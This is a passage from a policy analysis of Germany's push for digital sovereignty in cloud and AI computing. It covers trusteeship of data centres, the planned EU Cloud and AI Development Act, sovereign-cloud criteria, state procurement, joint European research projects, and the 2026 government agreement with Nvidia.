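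In an emergency, the state could also take control of the site. In 2022 Germany placed the local subsidiaries of the Russian energy companies Gazprom and Rosneft under trusteeship. Marvin Schulz's comparison with Russian gas in the Bundestag debate suggests the same solution, but it would work less well for a hyperscaler's data centre than for a gas storage site, which a trustee can fill with gas from Norway. The data centre's trustee would have the buildings and computers but might lack the passwords, software updates and engineers who know the system.

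Critics can also point out that grid connections and industrial land are limited, so a hyperscaler's new campus may take a site or connection that a European provider needed. The campus also makes the hyperscaler's service faster and more attractive, which draws in customers who then find it hard to leave. Wehnes sets a stricter standard than Wildberger: "Real sovereignty only comes once operators are fully subject to European law."

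The government takes a position between the two. It says it welcomes investment from outside the EU but aims mainly to strengthen German and European companies, especially small and medium-sized firms and start-ups. This preference hardly appears in the measures that determine whether a data centre gets built. Faster grid connections, cheaper electricity and easier permits would help Google as much as Stackit. Only the technology measures favour European companies, and they mostly concern research, European rules and the state's own purchases.

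Wildberger's claim about "every" data centre is therefore too broad. A new data centre in Germany usually gives German authorities more influence than one abroad, but whether it reduces dependence on American companies depends on who runs it and whose customers it serves. The government's two capacity targets measure neither, so Germany could double its capacity while the American share of the cloud market rises.

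### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Three of the strategy's 28 measures rely on the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Commission was to propose it in spring 2026. Germany's position, as the government set it out in March, has several parts:

- transparent criteria for sovereign cloud services that apply throughout Europe
- open standards, so that services from different providers work together
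- simpler public procurement of European services, for instance through a European marketplace
- binding requirements and incentives to use European and local technology in building and running data centres

The last demand is the most far-reaching. It is also the vaguest, because the government specifies no minimum share. AI sites could not meet a high minimum, because most of their spending goes on foreign chips.

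The criteria could be based on ownership or on safeguards. France's SecNumCloud label applies the stricter ownership test. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24 per cent of the provider, and all non-EU shareholders together at most 39 per cent. These limits exclude Amazon's Brandenburg cloud but allow a European company to offer American software. Amazon could qualify for a label based only on safeguards such as encryption and European staff.

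In October 2025 the Commission published a framework for buying cloud services for the EU institutions, which scores providers on eight aspects. Supply chains count for 20 per cent of the score and legal jurisdiction for 10 per cent, so a provider fully exposed to American law could still score 90 out of 100. The framework therefore also lets buyers set a minimum level for each aspect and reject providers that fall below it. If the new act adopts this method, the minimum levels will matter more than the total score.

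Public buyers will have to wait for the new rules. Most of the Data Act's rules took effect about three and a half years after the Commission proposed it in February 2022. On the same schedule, a law proposed in spring 2026 would apply from late 2029. By then, operators will have ordered nearly all the equipment needed to meet the 2030 targets.

### The state as a customer

The government can act sooner through its own purchases. It promised to tender for a sovereign AI cloud platform for public authorities, including the federal security agencies. The platform is to become part of the *Deutschland-Stack*, a planned set of shared technology for the administration. It should use open standards and include open-source components, whose code anyone may inspect and develop further. Under the strategy's general deadline, the government intends to start the tender by March 2027.

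The plan also calls for several cloud providers instead of one. This protects an authority if one company fails or raises its prices, but it would protect much less against sanctions if most of the providers were American. The award criteria therefore matter more than the number of providers, and the government has to write them before the EU agrees on a common definition.

The federal administration is moving more of its work from state-run data centres to the cloud, because its own infrastructure could not always adapt and grow as needed. It wants to use commercial services that are European "where possible". If ministries often conclude that they cannot use European services, the move could make the state more dependent on American companies.

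The government's promise to act as an anchor customer is less firm. It wants to "advance solutions" through a discussion platform on digital sovereignty, and it mentions no budget. A five-year federal contract for €200 million of AI computing a year would do more, because a European provider could use it to seek a bank loan. At €2 per chip-hour, the contract would pay for about 11,000 chips running around the clock, roughly the number with which Telekom opened its Munich site.

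Some public bodies have already changed suppliers. In 2025 Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 official mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software. But email is one of the easier services to replace, and the state spent years preparing.

### Joint European projects

Important Projects of Common European Interest (IPCEI) are schemes through which the EU lets member states give joint research subsidies that its state aid rules would otherwise forbid. Companies can receive money for research and a first industrial application, but not for ordinary production, so the schemes do not pay for large commercial data centres.

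The first cloud project was approved in December 2023. Seven countries, including Germany, may spend up to €1.2 billion on it, and they expected companies to add €1.4 billion. The total is less than a third of the €8.8 billion that Amazon promised to invest around Frankfurt by 2026. It will therefore be hard to change market shares with research subsidies alone, even though software that many companies share can be worth more than the same sum spent on servers.

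In the strategy, the government promised to continue this work and connect it with three further projects. The first would develop a large shared AI model and training methods for particular industries, the second concerns distributed computing close to users, and the third would develop European AI chips and prepare them for use in data centres. A competitive chip takes several years to design and test, so these projects are more relevant to the hardware of the 2030s than to the 2030 target.

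### The agreement with Nvidia

On 19 October 2026 the economics and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia at an investment summit in Berlin, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026). They want to bring industrial AI into widespread use and build an ecosystem for it in Europe, as Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI* reports. The focus is on physical AI, which controls robots, machines and cars.

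About a dozen German companies were expected to take part, including Siemens, Audi and the AI company Black Forest Labs (*Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia*, 2026). The ministries also want specialised, open industrial models and benefits for smaller firms (EconoTimes, *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan*, 2026). Nvidia said it plans to invest in four German start-ups: Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace. The money is part of a commitment of nearly $10 billion in Europe (Stanciuc, *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*, 2026).

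The agreement builds on Telekom's Munich data centre and on SOOFI, a German research project for open language models. Hintze reports in *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung* that SOOFI received €20 million from the federal government and presented its first model, with 30 billion parameters, in August. SOOFI's funding had run out in the summer, but the project is now expected to continue. Nvidia would contribute its Blackwell AI chips, engineers and software, including CUDA.

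The government gave no figures for the agreement, but press reports mentioned a sum in the hundreds of millions of euros. At Lübbenau's hardware cost per megawatt, €500 million would buy about 12 MW of AI computers, less than 1 per cent of the 1,330 MW still needed to meet the AI target. The agreement will therefore add little capacity, and any significant effect will have to come from the models it produces.

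Chancellor Friedrich Merz sees no conflict between using American technology and digital sovereignty. When Nvidia and Telekom announced their plans for an industrial cloud in June 2025, he said the cooperation could be an "important step for Germany's digital sovereignty", according to OODA Loop's *Deutsche Telekom, Nvidia to build AI cloud for industry in Germany*. At the summit he argued that Germany's real advantage was the data held by its many medium-sized companies, and asked them to be open to AI. On this view, Germany has to buy Nvidia's chips anyway and should use them to become strong in a field where it has knowledge that others lack. The summit also brought new investment from Amazon, according to Euronews' *Investment summit* (2026), so the government was courting suppliers at two of the four layers.

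Five researchers whom the Science Media Center consulted before the announcement considered the government's cooperation with Nvidia sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*). They thought Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific applications of AI, which are also the focus of the agreement.

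Alex Januschewsky, a consultant from Salzburg, is more critical in *Der Kanzler trifft den Lieferanten* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told the summit that it pained him to see how far Germany had fallen behind, and advised it to "just get to work". Januschewsky replies that Europe's problem is that others own the machines it works on, not that it lacks motivation. He is right about the chips, though refusing to cooperate would not give Germany an alternative to them.

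Open models could reduce dependence at one level, because any company may download them and run them on its own computers, but only if they also work well on chips from makers other than Nvidia. Nvidia has little reason to help with that. However, if German firms contribute their production data, competitors in China and the United States can also use the resulting models. Hintze notes that it is still unclear who will own the models, how the money will be divided and which contributions are binding.
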